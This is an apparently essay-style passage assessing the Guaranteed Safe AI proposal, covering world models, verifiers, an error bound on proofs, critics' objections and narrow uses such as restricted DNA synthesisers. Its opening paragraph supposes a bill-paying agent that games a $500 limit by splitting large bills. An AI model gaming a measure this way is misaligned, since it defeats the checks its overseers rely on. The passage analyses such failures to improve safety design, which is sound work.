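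A specification can use a simpler measure in place of harm, but a system that is good at reaching its goals may satisfy the measure and still cause the harm. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The $500 limit is a simple measure of whether a payment is risky, and an agent rewarded for paying bills quickly could learn to stay within it by splitting large bills.

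A follow-up post, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, names Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the sources of the two most substantive critiques. A commenter on the post asks how anyone could produce a "sound overapproximation of human psychology", meaning a model that includes every way people might react and perhaps some ways they wouldn't. If the model allows almost any reaction to any message, the verifier can't approve any message, but if it leaves out some real reactions, the guarantee doesn't cover them. Another comment calls it "risible" to claim that people will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties.

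The 2024 paper has several replies to objections like these. One is that a guarantee can take errors in the world model into account. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million, a property proved for 1,000 steps holds with at least 99.9% probability, but if ε is one in a thousand, that bound drops to about 37%. The formula is sound, but someone has to justify the value of ε, and for human reactions that may be as hard as building the model.

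Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that the world model could list a range of possible behaviours for each person, instead of predicting one, and the verifier could check them all. Robot engineers already do this by assuming a person may walk in any direction up to a certain speed. This works well for collisions because a small set of speeds and directions covers nearly everything that matters, but nobody has a similarly short list of the ways a message might mislead someone.

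Another reply is that an AI system that can carry out complicated and dangerous plans must predict the world well, so a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This is a reasonable argument that such a model could exist, but people also need to be able to check it, and a model inside the AI might be as unreadable as a robot policy's parameters. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that accuracy may trade off against interpretability when the model has to describe human behaviour.

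Their most convincing reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. That makes them easier to check, just as a written tolerance is easier to check than a toolmaker's instinct. But this helps only with assumptions that someone thought to include, and the saved card number is dangerous because nobody thought to include it.

The paper also predicts that AI will do much of the work of writing proofs, which has held up well, since AI systems now produce long computer-checked proofs. Specifications are harder to automate because no program can confirm that a definition of harm includes everything people care about, whereas a small program can confirm that a proof is valid. AI systems could still help by proposing definitions and finding cases where two definitions give different results, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest.

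The proposal is much more practical where the harm is narrow. The paper's examples include a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI hardware that works only in a certain location, and a DNA synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens. A commenter on the follow-up post agrees with much of the criticism but still thinks part of the plan is worth saving, especially using AI to improve software security.

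These examples resemble fixtures because each blocks a specific set of actions, no matter who requests them. They also share the limits of the payee list. A synthesiser that blocks 100 listed pathogens gives no protection against one that is missing from the list. Experts therefore have to keep the list up to date, and the AI systems that use the machine must not be able to edit it.
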